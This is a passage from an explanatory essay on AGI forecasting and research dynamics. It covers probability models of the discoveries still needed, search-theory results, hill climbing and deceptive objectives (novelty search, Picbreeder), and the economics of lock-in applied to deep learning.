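| Two in sequence | 26% | 59% | 20 years |
| Three in sequence | 8% | 32% | 30 years |
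| Three in parallel | 25% | 65% | 18 years |

Two forecasters could therefore agree about how hard each discovery is and still differ by a factor of eight in the probability they give to reaching general intelligence within the next decade, because one thinks a single discovery is missing and the other thinks three are. More money and more researchers can shorten the wait for each discovery, but they can't allow work on several discoveries at once if nobody can see the next problem until the current one is solved, as sometimes happened with Newman's driverless cars.

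If we don't know how many discoveries remain, a decade without AGI can make success in the following decade more likely. Suppose AGI is equally likely to need one, two or three discoveries, made in sequence, and each takes ten years on average. The chance of AGI in the first decade is then 33%. If the decade passes without AGI and we can't tell which discoveries researchers have made, the chance for the next decade rises to 40%, because they have probably made some of them. If we can tell that they have made none, it stays at 33%. If we were also unsure of the ten-year average, a decade without any discovery would lead us to expect longer waits, and the chance would fall.

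Davidson built the same idea into two extensions of his model. In the conjunctive version, AGI requires several independent goals, and researchers can work on them in any order. In the sequential version, they must complete steps in order, at most one a year. Both versions make AGI very unlikely in the early years of research, as they should. To compare them fairly with the simple model, he adjusted each to keep the chance of AGI in the first 100 years the same.

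The extensions barely changed his forecast. With a first-year chance of 1/300 in the simple model, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two goals and 6.9% with 100. It rose because the extra goals moved probability from the early years to later ones. After about 50 years, the sequential version gave yearly chances similar to the simple model's.

This is consistent with the table, where every additional discovery makes success in the next decade less likely. Davidson's models assume only that at least one goal remains, so researchers might have completed 99 of the 100 goals by 2020.

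In an appendix, he shows what happens if we know that several goals remain. He applies Laplace's rule to each goal and assumes that researchers have worked on all of them since 1956.

| Independent goals known to remain in 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 61% |
| Two | 4% | 37% |
| Three | 0.8% | 22% |

These figures would be the same if there had been 1,000 goals in 1956 and researchers had already achieved 997 of them. Since the model treats the goals as independent, even 997 successes give no reason to expect the other three to be easy. Davidson points out that this is a strong assumption. Defenders of the ladder view would reject it, because they think the obstacles researchers have already overcome are good evidence about the rest. Supporters of the discovery view can reply that researchers usually solve the easier problems first, so the remaining ones are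 probably harder than average. Both effects are plausible, and a model that assumes independence can't be used to tell which is larger.

### Eight drawers

Researchers also try approaches one after another, giving up on each as it fails. We might expect each failure to make the next approach more likely to succeed, because fewer remain, or less likely, because the whole search may be hopeless. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) show in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* that both reactions can be partly right.

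They imagine someone looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that an assistant put it in the desk, where it is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers, and a 20% chance that it is somewhere else. Each drawer therefore starts with a 10% chance. We can think of "somewhere else" as two more drawers that the person cannot open, each also with a 10% chance.

Once seven drawers have turned out to be empty, the eighth drawer and the two imaginary ones are equally likely to hold the letter. The chance that the letter is in the eighth drawer, and therefore in the desk at all, is one in three.

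| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

If AI approaches were like these drawers, repeated failures would make it reasonable to be more confident that the next approach will work, but less confident that any of the remaining ones will. Someone raising money for a new approach and someone who thinks the whole project will fail could both be reasoning correctly from the same history.

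The result is different for someone who starts out certain. Falk and colleagues mention a story in which Sherlock Holmes deduces that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. If he is completely certain, finding five of them empty leaves him sure that the pearl is in the sixth. Anyone certain that one of the known approaches will produce general intelligence is in the same position. No failure can lower their confidence that one will work, and each failure makes them more confident in the approaches that haven't been tried.

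### When the list has no end

Unlike with the drawers, nobody has a complete list of possible approaches to AI, and researchers may need one that no one has thought of yet. If the list never ends, the approaches' chances of working have to shrink somewhere along it, because equal chances, however small, would eventually add up to more than 100%.

Suppose researchers try the most promising approaches first. The first has a 40% chance of being the right one, the next 20%, the next 10%, and so on, halving each time. These chances add up to 80%, the same as for the desk.

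| Failed approaches so far | Some approach will work | The next approach will work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% |

This time both chances fall with every failure. If the chances along the list shrank more slowly, the chance for the next approach could rise for a while, but not forever. Earlier failures alone therefore don't show that the next approach is more likely to succeed. We would also need to know roughly how many serious candidates there are.

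Researchers can't be sure that an approach has failed, either. They once gave up on neural networks and later returned to them with great success. Suppose, similarly, that a person searching the drawer that holds the letter overlooks it half the time. After seven apparently empty drawers, there is still a 69% chance that the letter is in the desk, but only a 15% chance that it is in the eighth drawer. The best plan may then include searching some of the earlier drawers again.

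Benkert and Letina (2025), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, ask when a rational researcher should stop looking. In their model, infinitely many possible projects are arranged along a line in order of cost, which rises without limit. There is some chance that no project works. Otherwise exactly one does, and it is equally likely to be anywhere on the line. In each period the researcher decides how much more of the line to examine.

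They prove that if the search is worth starting, the researcher should never stop until it succeeds. Suppose the researcher planned a last round. In that round, the researcher would examine every project worth its cost, ending with one that only just broke even. If the whole round failed, the next projects would become slightly more likely to work, and they would cost almost the same as the break-even project. They would now be worth trying, so stopping would be a mistake.

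For example, suppose there is an 80% chance at the start that some project works. After the researcher has examined half the line without success, this chance falls to 67%, but any given stretch of the unexplored half is 1.67 times as likely to contain the answer as it was at the beginning. This multiplier can never exceed five, whereas costs have no limit, so the researcher examines smaller and smaller stretches, with their length falling towards zero. The researcher never gives up, so in the 20% of cases where no project works, the search goes on forever.

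Many economic models of research give a different result because they consider only one uncertain project. Each failure then makes the researcher, who has no other project that could benefit, more pessimistic until they eventually give up. Benkert and Letina warn that outsiders who think this way may mistake rational persistence for stubbornness. They suggest watching how intensely people pursue a line of research, not only whether they continue.

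Their result gives little support to the view that general intelligence is guaranteed. It shows that researchers can be right to continue even when they will never succeed, so a field's persistence isn't evidence that its goal is achievable. The model also assumes that researchers know what share of the possibilities they have examined. In AI nobody knows this, so we can't calculate how much more promising each failure makes the remaining approaches.

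### Dates that depend on a condition

Forecasters often ask separately whether AGI will arrive and when. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. In 2026, it reported that the median member of its expert panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Davidson's 20% estimate for the same date used a different definition and much less evidence.

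The panel's remaining 20% covers the possibilities that AGI is impossible, that researchers do not find a route or stop looking, and that the panel never agrees that a machine qualifies. Suppose a forecaster with this view also gives a median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Only half of the 80% falls before that date, so the forecaster's probability of AGI by then is 40%, not 50%.

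Dates from AI Futures, a non-profit forecasting group, are also conditional. To use a date like this, we need the chance that the condition holds and a forecast for the case where it doesn't. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model gives a 50% chance of AGI within ten years if the present approach is sufficient, and we think there is a 60% chance that it is. This case adds 30 percentage points to the overall chance of AGI within ten years. If the present approach is not sufficient and researchers need two more discoveries, one after the other, each taking ten years on average, the remaining 40% of cases add about 11 points, for a total of 41%. If they need three, the total is 33%.

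## Local optima and misleading signs of progress

Researchers often start from a method that already works, change something, and keep the change if the results improve. Computer scientists call this hill climbing. A field that works this way can make sensible decisions at every step and still get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change improves the results but a very different method would. The forecasting models instead treat research as a series of attempts that each succeed or fail.

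### Why hill climbing stops

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman studied the problem with the NK model, which he developed in the 1980s. A system has N parts, each with two possible states, so it has 2^N configurations. Each part contributes a random number that depends on its own state and the states of K other parts, and the system's score is the average of these contributions. The climber changes one part at a time, keeping only changes that raise the score, until it reaches a peak, where no single change would raise it further.

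When K is 0, the parts don't affect each other. Each has a better state and a worse one, so the only peak is the configuration with every part in its better state. With ten parts, a climber that starts at random has five in their worse state on average, and it can fix them in any order.

When K is N − 1, every part affects every other. Changing one part gives all the contributions new random values, so a configuration's score is independent of the scores of its N neighbours. A configuration is a peak if it scores higher than all of those neighbours. Each of these N + 1 configurations is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that a given configuration is a peak is 1/(N + 1), and the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1). For ten parts, that is 1,024/11, or about 93.

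A climber doesn't get far on a landscape with so many peaks. At an average starting point, half of all configurations are better, and each improvement roughly halves that share. After three improvements, only about one in 16 is better, and there is a roughly even chance that no neighbouring configuration is. The climber can't tell from three successes in a row that the climb is about to end.

A climber that can change either one or two parts at a time is less likely to get stuck. It has 55 neighbours instead of ten, so only one configuration in 56 will stop it, and the expected number of peaks falls from 93 to 18. But it may have to test all 55 neighbours to find a single improvement.

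Whether step-by-step improvement works therefore depends on how strongly the parts interact. Multi-layer networks and backpropagation were each of little use without the other, so someone testing one change at a time could have rejected both. The 82 small steps of the NanoGPT speedrun suggest that changes to a single kind of model interact much less. Nobody knows the value of K for AI research as a whole. It could be low for small changes to an established method and high for moves from one approach to another.

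### A maze where getting closer doesn't help

Hill climbing also needs a score, and the score can be misleading. A deceptive objective is a measure of progress that leads a search away from the steps the goal requires. In a Chinese finger trap, for example, you have to push your fingers further in before you can get them out.

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested a deceptive objective on simulated robots that had to get through a maze. An evolutionary algorithm bred the small neural networks that controlled the robots, and the experiment compared two selection rules. The first favoured robots that finished close to the exit. The second, called novelty search, ignored the exit and favoured robots that finished far from where earlier robots had finished. The control used random selection.

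| Selection rule | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze without two outer walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 runs solved | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

The hard maze had dead ends that brought robots close to the exit, and the real route first led away from it. Rewarding robots for getting close to the exit worked no better than selecting them at random. Novelty search, when it succeeded, needed an average of 35,109 evaluations out of a maximum of 250,000. In the medium maze both methods always worked, but novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations (18,274 versus 56,334).

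The last column shows novelty search failing in a maze with two outer walls removed. A robot could earn a high novelty score by wandering into empty space in a slightly new direction, without learning anything about mazes. The search failed because there were too many easy ways to be different that had nothing to do with the task. A larger number of possible behaviours was not enough to cause failure, since novelty search solved the enclosed maze about as quickly as before when Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its path instead of its final one.

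The researchers' knowledge of the task also helped novelty search. They measured where robots finished, which is what matters in a maze, and they checked whether each robot had reached the exit to know when to stop the search.

### The skull that nobody was looking for

Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, provided a richer example. As Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe in *Picbreeder*, users evolved images and could build on ones that others had published. A small neural network drew each image by using each pixel's coordinates to compute its shade or colour. The user picked favourites from 15 images, and the program made altered copies of those images' networks for the next round.

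One line of images led to a convincing skull in 74 generations. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who picked them weren't trying to make a skull. These earlier images were stepping stones, which are results that make a later result reachable whether or not they resemble it.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then tried to produce six Picbreeder images on purpose. They used the same evolutionary algorithm and the same kind of network, but replaced the users' choices with a score for similarity to the target image. Each run had 150 images per generation and up to 30,000 generations.

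| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Only 26 of the 120 runs succeeded. The skull had originally appeared after users had seen about 1,100 images along its line of descent, but 4.5 million images per run were not enough to find it again. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate similarity score would have made the search less successful, because the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye and the search would have been more likely to discard them.

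The comparison is less fair than it looks, because Picbreeder's users didn't have to produce a skull and would have accepted a teapot instead. Measuring how quickly they reached the skull ignores all the other results that would have satisfied them. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve the skull again from scratch. They think we should judge a search by whether it keeps producing interesting things. That is a reasonable standard for Picbreeder, but general intelligence is a particular target, and a search that always finds something interesting might never find it.

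Whether aiming at the target failed also depended on the search method. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that evolution towards Picbreeder targets works better when the algorithm also preserves a variety of good solutions. Gradient descent, the method normally used to train neural networks, reproduces the images well if the network's structure is fixed in advance.

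### From images to research

Stanley and Lehman extended the argument to science, education and invention in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. The stepping stones to an ambitious goal usually don't resemble the goal.
2. A measure of progress towards the goal favours whatever resembles it.
3. So following the measure leads people past the stepping stones.
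4. People will therefore achieve more by collecting interesting discoveries than by aiming at the goal.

The chapter *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps in choosing which direction to take. The steps that lead to such an objective may also look unrelated to it. For example, engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and these chips later made deep learning practical, but a plan for general intelligence written in 1990 would probably not have included work on video game graphics.

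The step from the third premise to the fourth is weaker, because researchers have more information than the algorithm in the maze, which received one number per robot. A person looking at the maze from above would see that the direct route is blocked and choose a path that first leads away from the exit. Researchers can similarly accept worse results for a while if a theory gives them reason to expect better ones later. People can also judge which behaviours are relevant, which a search for novelty alone does not do. In another maze experiment, Woolley and Stanley combined novelty search with a human user who picked out the interesting behaviours.

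Research resembles the maze without its outer walls, because a paper can be new and useless in endless ways. On Picbreeder, human taste kept the search from wandering off, and that taste is hard to replace. Earle and colleagues replaced the users with AI models that can interpret images, and judged the resulting collection less varied and evocative than the human one. People had gone from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while a model reached its car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. Adding some random choices increased the variety but lowered the quality.

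People have also reached ambitious goals by aiming at them. The Apollo programme put astronauts on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. A defender of the book can reply that rockets already existed, so most of the stepping stones were in place. Protein folding is harder to reconcile with the book's argument. Biologists had wanted for about fifty years to predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, and a contest had scored their attempts every two years since 1994. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to laboratory accuracy for most of the proteins in the contest. Pursuing a higher score didn't mislead researchers enough to prevent this, although AlphaFold 2 relied on attention, a technique other researchers had developed for machine translation.

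These cases suggest that pursuing an objective directly succeeds when people can work out the remaining steps, or when someone else has already found the unexpected ones, so they don't support a general rule against objectives. But they give little reason to expect the same approach to produce general intelligence. Nobody knows the remaining steps, and a field that pursues the same few benchmarks may produce fewer of the unexpected results it will later need.

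### Ways out in many dimensions

Another reply is that real searches rarely get stuck on true peaks. In training a neural network, each parameter is a dimension and lower error is better, so the equivalent of a peak is a valley floor from which every direction leads up. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argue that when there are many dimensions, the main difficulty is saddle points rather than valley floors. At a saddle point, as at the top of a mountain pass, the ground is flat but rises in some directions and falls in others.

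If each direction at a flat spot were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them curve up would be about one in a thousand with ten directions and about one in 10^30 with 100. Real directions aren't independent, but almost every flat spot in a very large space could still have a way down. Dauphin and colleagues add that the high, nearly flat ground around a saddle can slow training so much that the saddle looks like a local minimum. They propose a training method that escapes saddles faster.

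If research worked like a search in many dimensions, a field that seemed stuck would usually have a way forward that researchers hadn't noticed. New ideas and tools also add dimensions, so a former peak can gain a path upward. Cheap graphics chips did something like this for neural networks, because researchers could then improve the networks by making them larger.

However, extra dimensions don't always help. They help much less when neighbouring configurations have unrelated scores, as in the NK model with K at its maximum. There, going from 10 parts to 20 reduces the share of configurations that are peaks only from 1 in 11 to 1 in 21, while the expected number of peaks rises from 93 to almost 50,000. In the hard maze, the algorithm could add connections to its networks, which gave it new dimensions to search, but it still failed in 37 of 40 runs when it selected for closeness to the exit.

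Finding the way out is also much easier for a network than for a research field. Backpropagation calculates the slope for every parameter at once. Researchers have to test their ideas more or less one at a time, and they often can't try an idea in tiny amounts, since half a new architecture may not work at all. Suppose there are 1,000 plausible changes and only one leads out. A field that can test 20 a year will take 25 years on average to find it. Dauphin and colleagues' result is a good reason to doubt that a stalled field has reached a true peak, but not a reason to expect progress to resume soon.

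### Perfect scores on poor foundations

A search can even reach the best possible score and still be in a bad position to make further progress. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make this case with the Picbreeder skull in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They took a network with the same layered structure as the evolved one, gave it random parameters, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. Its image was practically identical to the evolved network's.

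The networks were very different inside. Each took only a position in the image as input, so the researchers could draw each neuron's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network was a patchwork that showed no symmetry until the final layer. Changing a single parameter of the evolved network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, but any such change to the trained network only distorted the image.

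Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what should be one regularity, such as the two sides of a face, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They attribute the difference to the order of learning. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry long before any image resembled a skull, and every later image inherited it. The other network was trained directly on the target image, and reorganising it afterwards might be very difficult or even impossible. Two systems with identical scores could therefore differ greatly in how well they support further development.

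They suspect that LLMs have the same problem, since arithmetic and calculus appear together in the training data and an LLM may learn separate tricks for each. In their test, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers three times out of three, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. GPT-4 got both right. This may mean that more training had unified its arithmetic, or only that it had covered more cases, and correct answers alone aren't enough to tell which. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the point theoretically: two networks can match on all the observed data and still respond differently to interventions.

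The evidence comes from very small networks that each draw one image. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and say that more data, other architectures or a different use of gradient descent might prevent the problem. Woolley and Stanley's experiment also suggests that gradient descent isn't the only cause. When their evolutionary algorithm did reproduce the crescent by aiming at it, the network had about 20 functions instead of the original seven.

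Later work qualifies the claim about training. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that gradient descent can produce partly organised networks, with reusable and recognisable features, if the number of layers suits the image and the right connections are present. They produced these networks by repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others and retraining the rest. Other ways of cutting the network to the same size didn't work. Even when they started with the evolved network's own wiring, training never recovered that network's solution.

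Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the internal difference affects later learning. They trained both kinds of network for 30 cycles to change one region of an image, for example by opening and closing the skull's mouth, and then measured the damage to the rest of the picture. The evolved networks kept the skull largely intact, while the conventionally trained ones gradually corrupted it. But when the new task broke the face's symmetry by painting an X on one side, both kinds deteriorated badly. So the evolved networks' internal structure helped only with changes that suited it. A research approach could similarly make some later discoveries easier and others harder.

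Defenders of scaling can point out that Kumar and colleagues expected the damage to be worst at the frontiers of knowledge, where data is scarce, but AI systems have since produced new mathematical proofs. These proofs are evidence against a severe version of the problem, at least in a field with exact rules and quick checks. They are weaker evidence about learning continually from experience, which is closer to what the forgetting experiments measured.

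The damage may also be partly repairable. In the 2026 experiments, networks forgot less if their initial training pushed them to copy the internal organisation of a well-organised network or, in a simpler task, to treat both sides of a symmetric curve alike. Both remedies require knowing the right organisation in advance, and nobody knows what that is for a network as large as an LLM.

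## How a research field gets locked in

Researchers can get stuck on a local optimum even when working alone, but a field can also get stuck because its members influence one another. If a method becomes more useful as more people work on it, an early lead can grow until nobody gains by switching, even when a better method exists. Economists call this lock-in. They developed the theory by studying railways, typewriters and video recorders, and critics of deep learning have since applied it to AI.

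### How an early lead becomes permanent

The rails are 4 feet 8½ inches apart on more than half of the world's railway routes. Puffert's *Path Dependence* traces this width to the engineer George Stephenson, who had used it on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it for the first modern railways. Engineers have usually preferred broader tracks, but they had good reason to match each new line to the lines it connected to. Economists call this path dependence, because the outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as the merits of the options.

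Arthur (1989) turned the idea into a model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. The model assumes increasing returns, meaning that each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next adopter. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each permanently chooses technology A or B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. In Puffert's version, a person's preferred technology starts out worth 10 to them and the other 8, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value.

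Suppose A has 50 adopters and B has 40. Someone with a taste for B gets a payoff of 14 from B and 13 from A, so they choose B. If A has 80 adopters and B has 55, the same person gets 15.5 from B and 16 from A, so they choose A. Once A leads by more than 20, everyone chooses A and its lead can only grow. B locks in the same way if it gets more than 20 ahead.

Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. It takes 441 adoptions on average for one technology to get 21 ahead, and both are equally likely to do so. If A is 10 ahead, its chance of winning is 74%. An observer who knew every payoff could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) showed that without increasing returns, the market would almost certainly end up evenly split, whatever order people arrived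 in.

Chance matters much less when one option is clearly more popular. If 52% of people prefer B, A still wins 16% of the time, but if 55% do, A wins only about 1.5% of the time.

Lock-in also becomes harder to undo as the lead grows. When A is 100 ahead, even people with a taste for B get 8 more from A than from B, so a subsidy of 5 for choosing B would not change anyone's choice.

A winning technology may look better than its rivals partly because it received more development after it won. Arthur suggests that petrol cars gained a decisive lead over steam cars in North America between about 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. Manufacturers then put their efforts into petrol. He cites engineering studies suggesting that a well-developed steam engine might have been preferable, though he is cautious about such claims. Comparing the petrol and steam cars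 of 1930 wouldn't show which technology had more potential, because petrol had received most of the development by then.

### An urn with one red and one blue ball

An urn model shows more simply how early chance can fix the later share of each colour. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat.

The chance that the first two balls are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both are blue is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Every possible split remains equally likely after any number of draws. The red share gradually settles, and *Polya's Urn* explains that it is equally likely to do so anywhere between 0 and 100%.

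Early draws have the most influence. The first one moves the red share from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Although neither color has a built-in advantage, red ends up in the majority 75% of the time if the first ball drawn is red, and 94% of the time if the first three are.

Neither colour takes over completely in this urn, because the feedback is too weak. The chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the number of balls of that colour, so with ten red balls and one blue, the chance of drawing red is 10 in 11. If it were proportional to the square of that number, the chance would be 100 in 101.

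This change is enough to produce a monopoly. In the original urn, if there is one blue ball and n red ones, the chance of drawing blue is 1/(n + 1). These chances shrink as red balls accumulate, but they add up to infinity, so blue is certain to come up again eventually. With squares, the chance is 1/(n² + 1), and these chances add up to a finite number, so blue may never come up again. There is a 54% chance that every later ball matches the first one.

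*Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* describes a proof by Khanin and Khanin that one colour eventually takes every draw if the exponent is above 1 (squaring means an exponent of 2). *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* reports that the shares even out over time if the exponent is below 1. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) adds that under strong feedback, a colour with more than half of a large number of balls will most likely stay ahead.

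Nobody knows the exponent for AI research. A minority approach could survive indefinitely with a small share of researchers if the exponent is about 1, but would eventually stop attracting anyone if it is well above 1.

### When lock-in is a mistake

In the urn and in the first version of Arthur's model, neither option is better for everyone, so it is hard to call any outcome a mistake. Arthur also considered a case in which everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption. B is worth only 4 at first but gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19. B would have been worth 31 after as many adoptions, but nobody has chosen it, so it is still worth 4. A promising but immature research method is in much the same position as B.

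In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis reply that anyone who knows how good B could become can profit from that knowledge. Suppose a company owns B. It could pay each of the first 20 adopters enough to make B as attractive as A, at a total cost of 63. Later adopters would gain more from B than from A, and the company could recover its 63 by charging about 20 of them for the difference.

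This remedy works poorly for research methods. A laboratory can patent a product or keep a technique secret for a while, but if it discovers that a neglected approach works, it usually can't charge everyone who later benefits.

Liebowitz and Margolis also distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- **First-degree:** an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A country that drives on the left is no worse off than one that drives on the right.
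- **Second-degree:** people later regret the choice, but they couldn't have known better when they made it.
- **Third-degree:** people choose or keep an inferior option although someone knows of a better one and there is a feasible way to get it.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only third-degree path dependence involves an avoidable mistake, and that people often use examples of the other two degrees to make it sound plausible.

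The best-known dispute is about the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that it won because schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY typewriters because they could hire people trained on them, and typists learned QWERTY because offices had those machines. In David's view, this kept out a better keyboard that August Dvorak patented in 1936. He cited a US Navy study in which retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

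Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). Their *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes the flaws in a Navy study that compared it with the Dvorak keyboard. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak machines got 75% faster, while 18 who had further training on QWERTY got 28% faster. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and according to one professor he had run this one himself.

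Other studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put the Dvorak keyboard's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. But Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's explanation of how typing schools helped QWERTY win. QWERTY is therefore a plausible example of an accident that set a lasting standard, though choosing it over Dvorak probably did little harm.

Early leads don't always last. Sony's Betamax had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years. Then VHS arrived, which could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax, and outsold it within months. Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who looked for lock-in to an inferior product in laboratory experiments and found none. But buyers could compare these products fairly easily, which is hard for researchers choosing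 between an established method and one that nobody has developed.

If AI researchers are following a wrong approach and have no way of knowing it, they are in the second-degree case. The case would become third-degree if they learned that another approach was better and worth switching to, but each waited for the others to switch first.

Researchers could also make an avoidable mistake while they still don't know which approach is better. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a model by the economist Robin Cowan in which each trial of a technology both improves it and reveals more about how good it is. Everyone benefits from what a trial reveals, but whoever runs it bears the cost, so people run too few trials of the less popular option. Liebowitz and Margolis count this as third-degree path dependence because a central planner could pay for the missing trials. By the same reasoning, AI researchers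 might be blameless for choosing the wrong approach but still make a mistake by testing too few alternatives.

### Chips, software and skills

In AI, a method becomes more useful as more people adopt it, largely because they build tools around it. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

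In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) apply the idea of lock-in to deep learning, which succeeded only once suitable chips and enough data were available. That success attracted investment, which paid for more data and computers and strengthened deep learning's position. The paper also mentions a similar case in nuclear power, where early military demand favoured a reactor design that was less suitable for civilian use.

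*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes how a lack of suitable hardware has held back artificial networks that work more like the brain. Neurons in the brain communicate in brief spikes and respond only when their inputs change. Artificial networks that do the same use much less energy than ordinary ones, and researchers have proposed them since the 1990s, but they are hard to run on standard chips. Because few people use them, chip makers have little reason to design chips for them.

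Some ideas are neglected for reasons other than hardware. Fishman and Hancox-Li also mention a feature of real neurons that programmers could often add to a network by changing a single line of code. Few have done so, because most researchers care about performance and don't treat resemblance to the brain as a goal in itself.

Software and skills also make it harder to leave a dominant method. Deep-learning libraries are built around backpropagation, so people who want a network to learn in another way may have to write their own tools. The transformer has also spread from translation to vision, speech recognition and protein folding. Fishman and Hancox-Li call this a second wave of unification, after deep learning pushed other methods aside around 2015. Vision researchers can now easily read papers about language, and techniques can move between the two fields. Researchers who abandon the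 shared method lose much of this exchange, along with the software and many of the colleagues who could help them.

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) argues that benchmarks create a similar loop, in which popular tests and popular kinds of model reinforce each other. For example, a benchmark made of exam questions favours a model trained on much of the internet over one designed to learn from very little data. If researchers judge the second model by its exam results, they have less reason to develop it or to write tests that would show its strengths.

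A single group may be unable to end the lock-in by itself. Suppose the standard method scores 70 on some test, a new one scores 60, and each point of improvement in the new one takes ten person-years of work. A hundred researchers would close the gap in a year, but a group of five would need 20 years, even if the standard method never improved.

Most researchers have little reason to keep an alternative approach alive, because they would usually receive only a small part of the benefit. Klinger and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology, even when society would benefit from work on an alternative. In another model, by Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus, companies race for the discoveries with the best short-term returns and neglect others that would be worth more in the long run.

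### Whether AI research has narrowed

Klinger and colleagues also tried to measure whether this was happening. They collected AI papers from a large public archive (about 110,000 in the 2020 version of their study) and used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to estimate what each paper was about. They then used the mix of topics to calculate the field's diversity in several ways.

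One common measure of diversity is the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random. Suppose a field has two unrelated topics, a distance of 1 apart. If the papers are evenly split, two random papers will be on different topics half the time, so the diversity is 0.5. If 90% of the papers are on one topic, the diversity falls to 0.18. The number of papers doesn't affect the result, so a field can grow quickly without becoming more diverse.

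The study found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in the preceding years. Research involving private companies was less diverse than academic research, and more influential. Company researchers specialised in deep-learning methods that need a lot of data and computation, and did less work on other AI methods, health applications, and AI's social and ethical effects.

These findings are consistent with lock-in but don't prove it, because researchers would also concentrate on deep learning if it were the best method. Topics are also an imperfect guide to methods, since a field could use a single method for a hundred applications.

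The study predates ChatGPT, and companies have since become more dominant. Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2025 that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023. If company research is still less diverse than academic research, this shift has probably made the field narrower. But the figure doesn't measure the diversity of ideas, since many models can come from one idea.

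### Why careful researchers can choose the worse method

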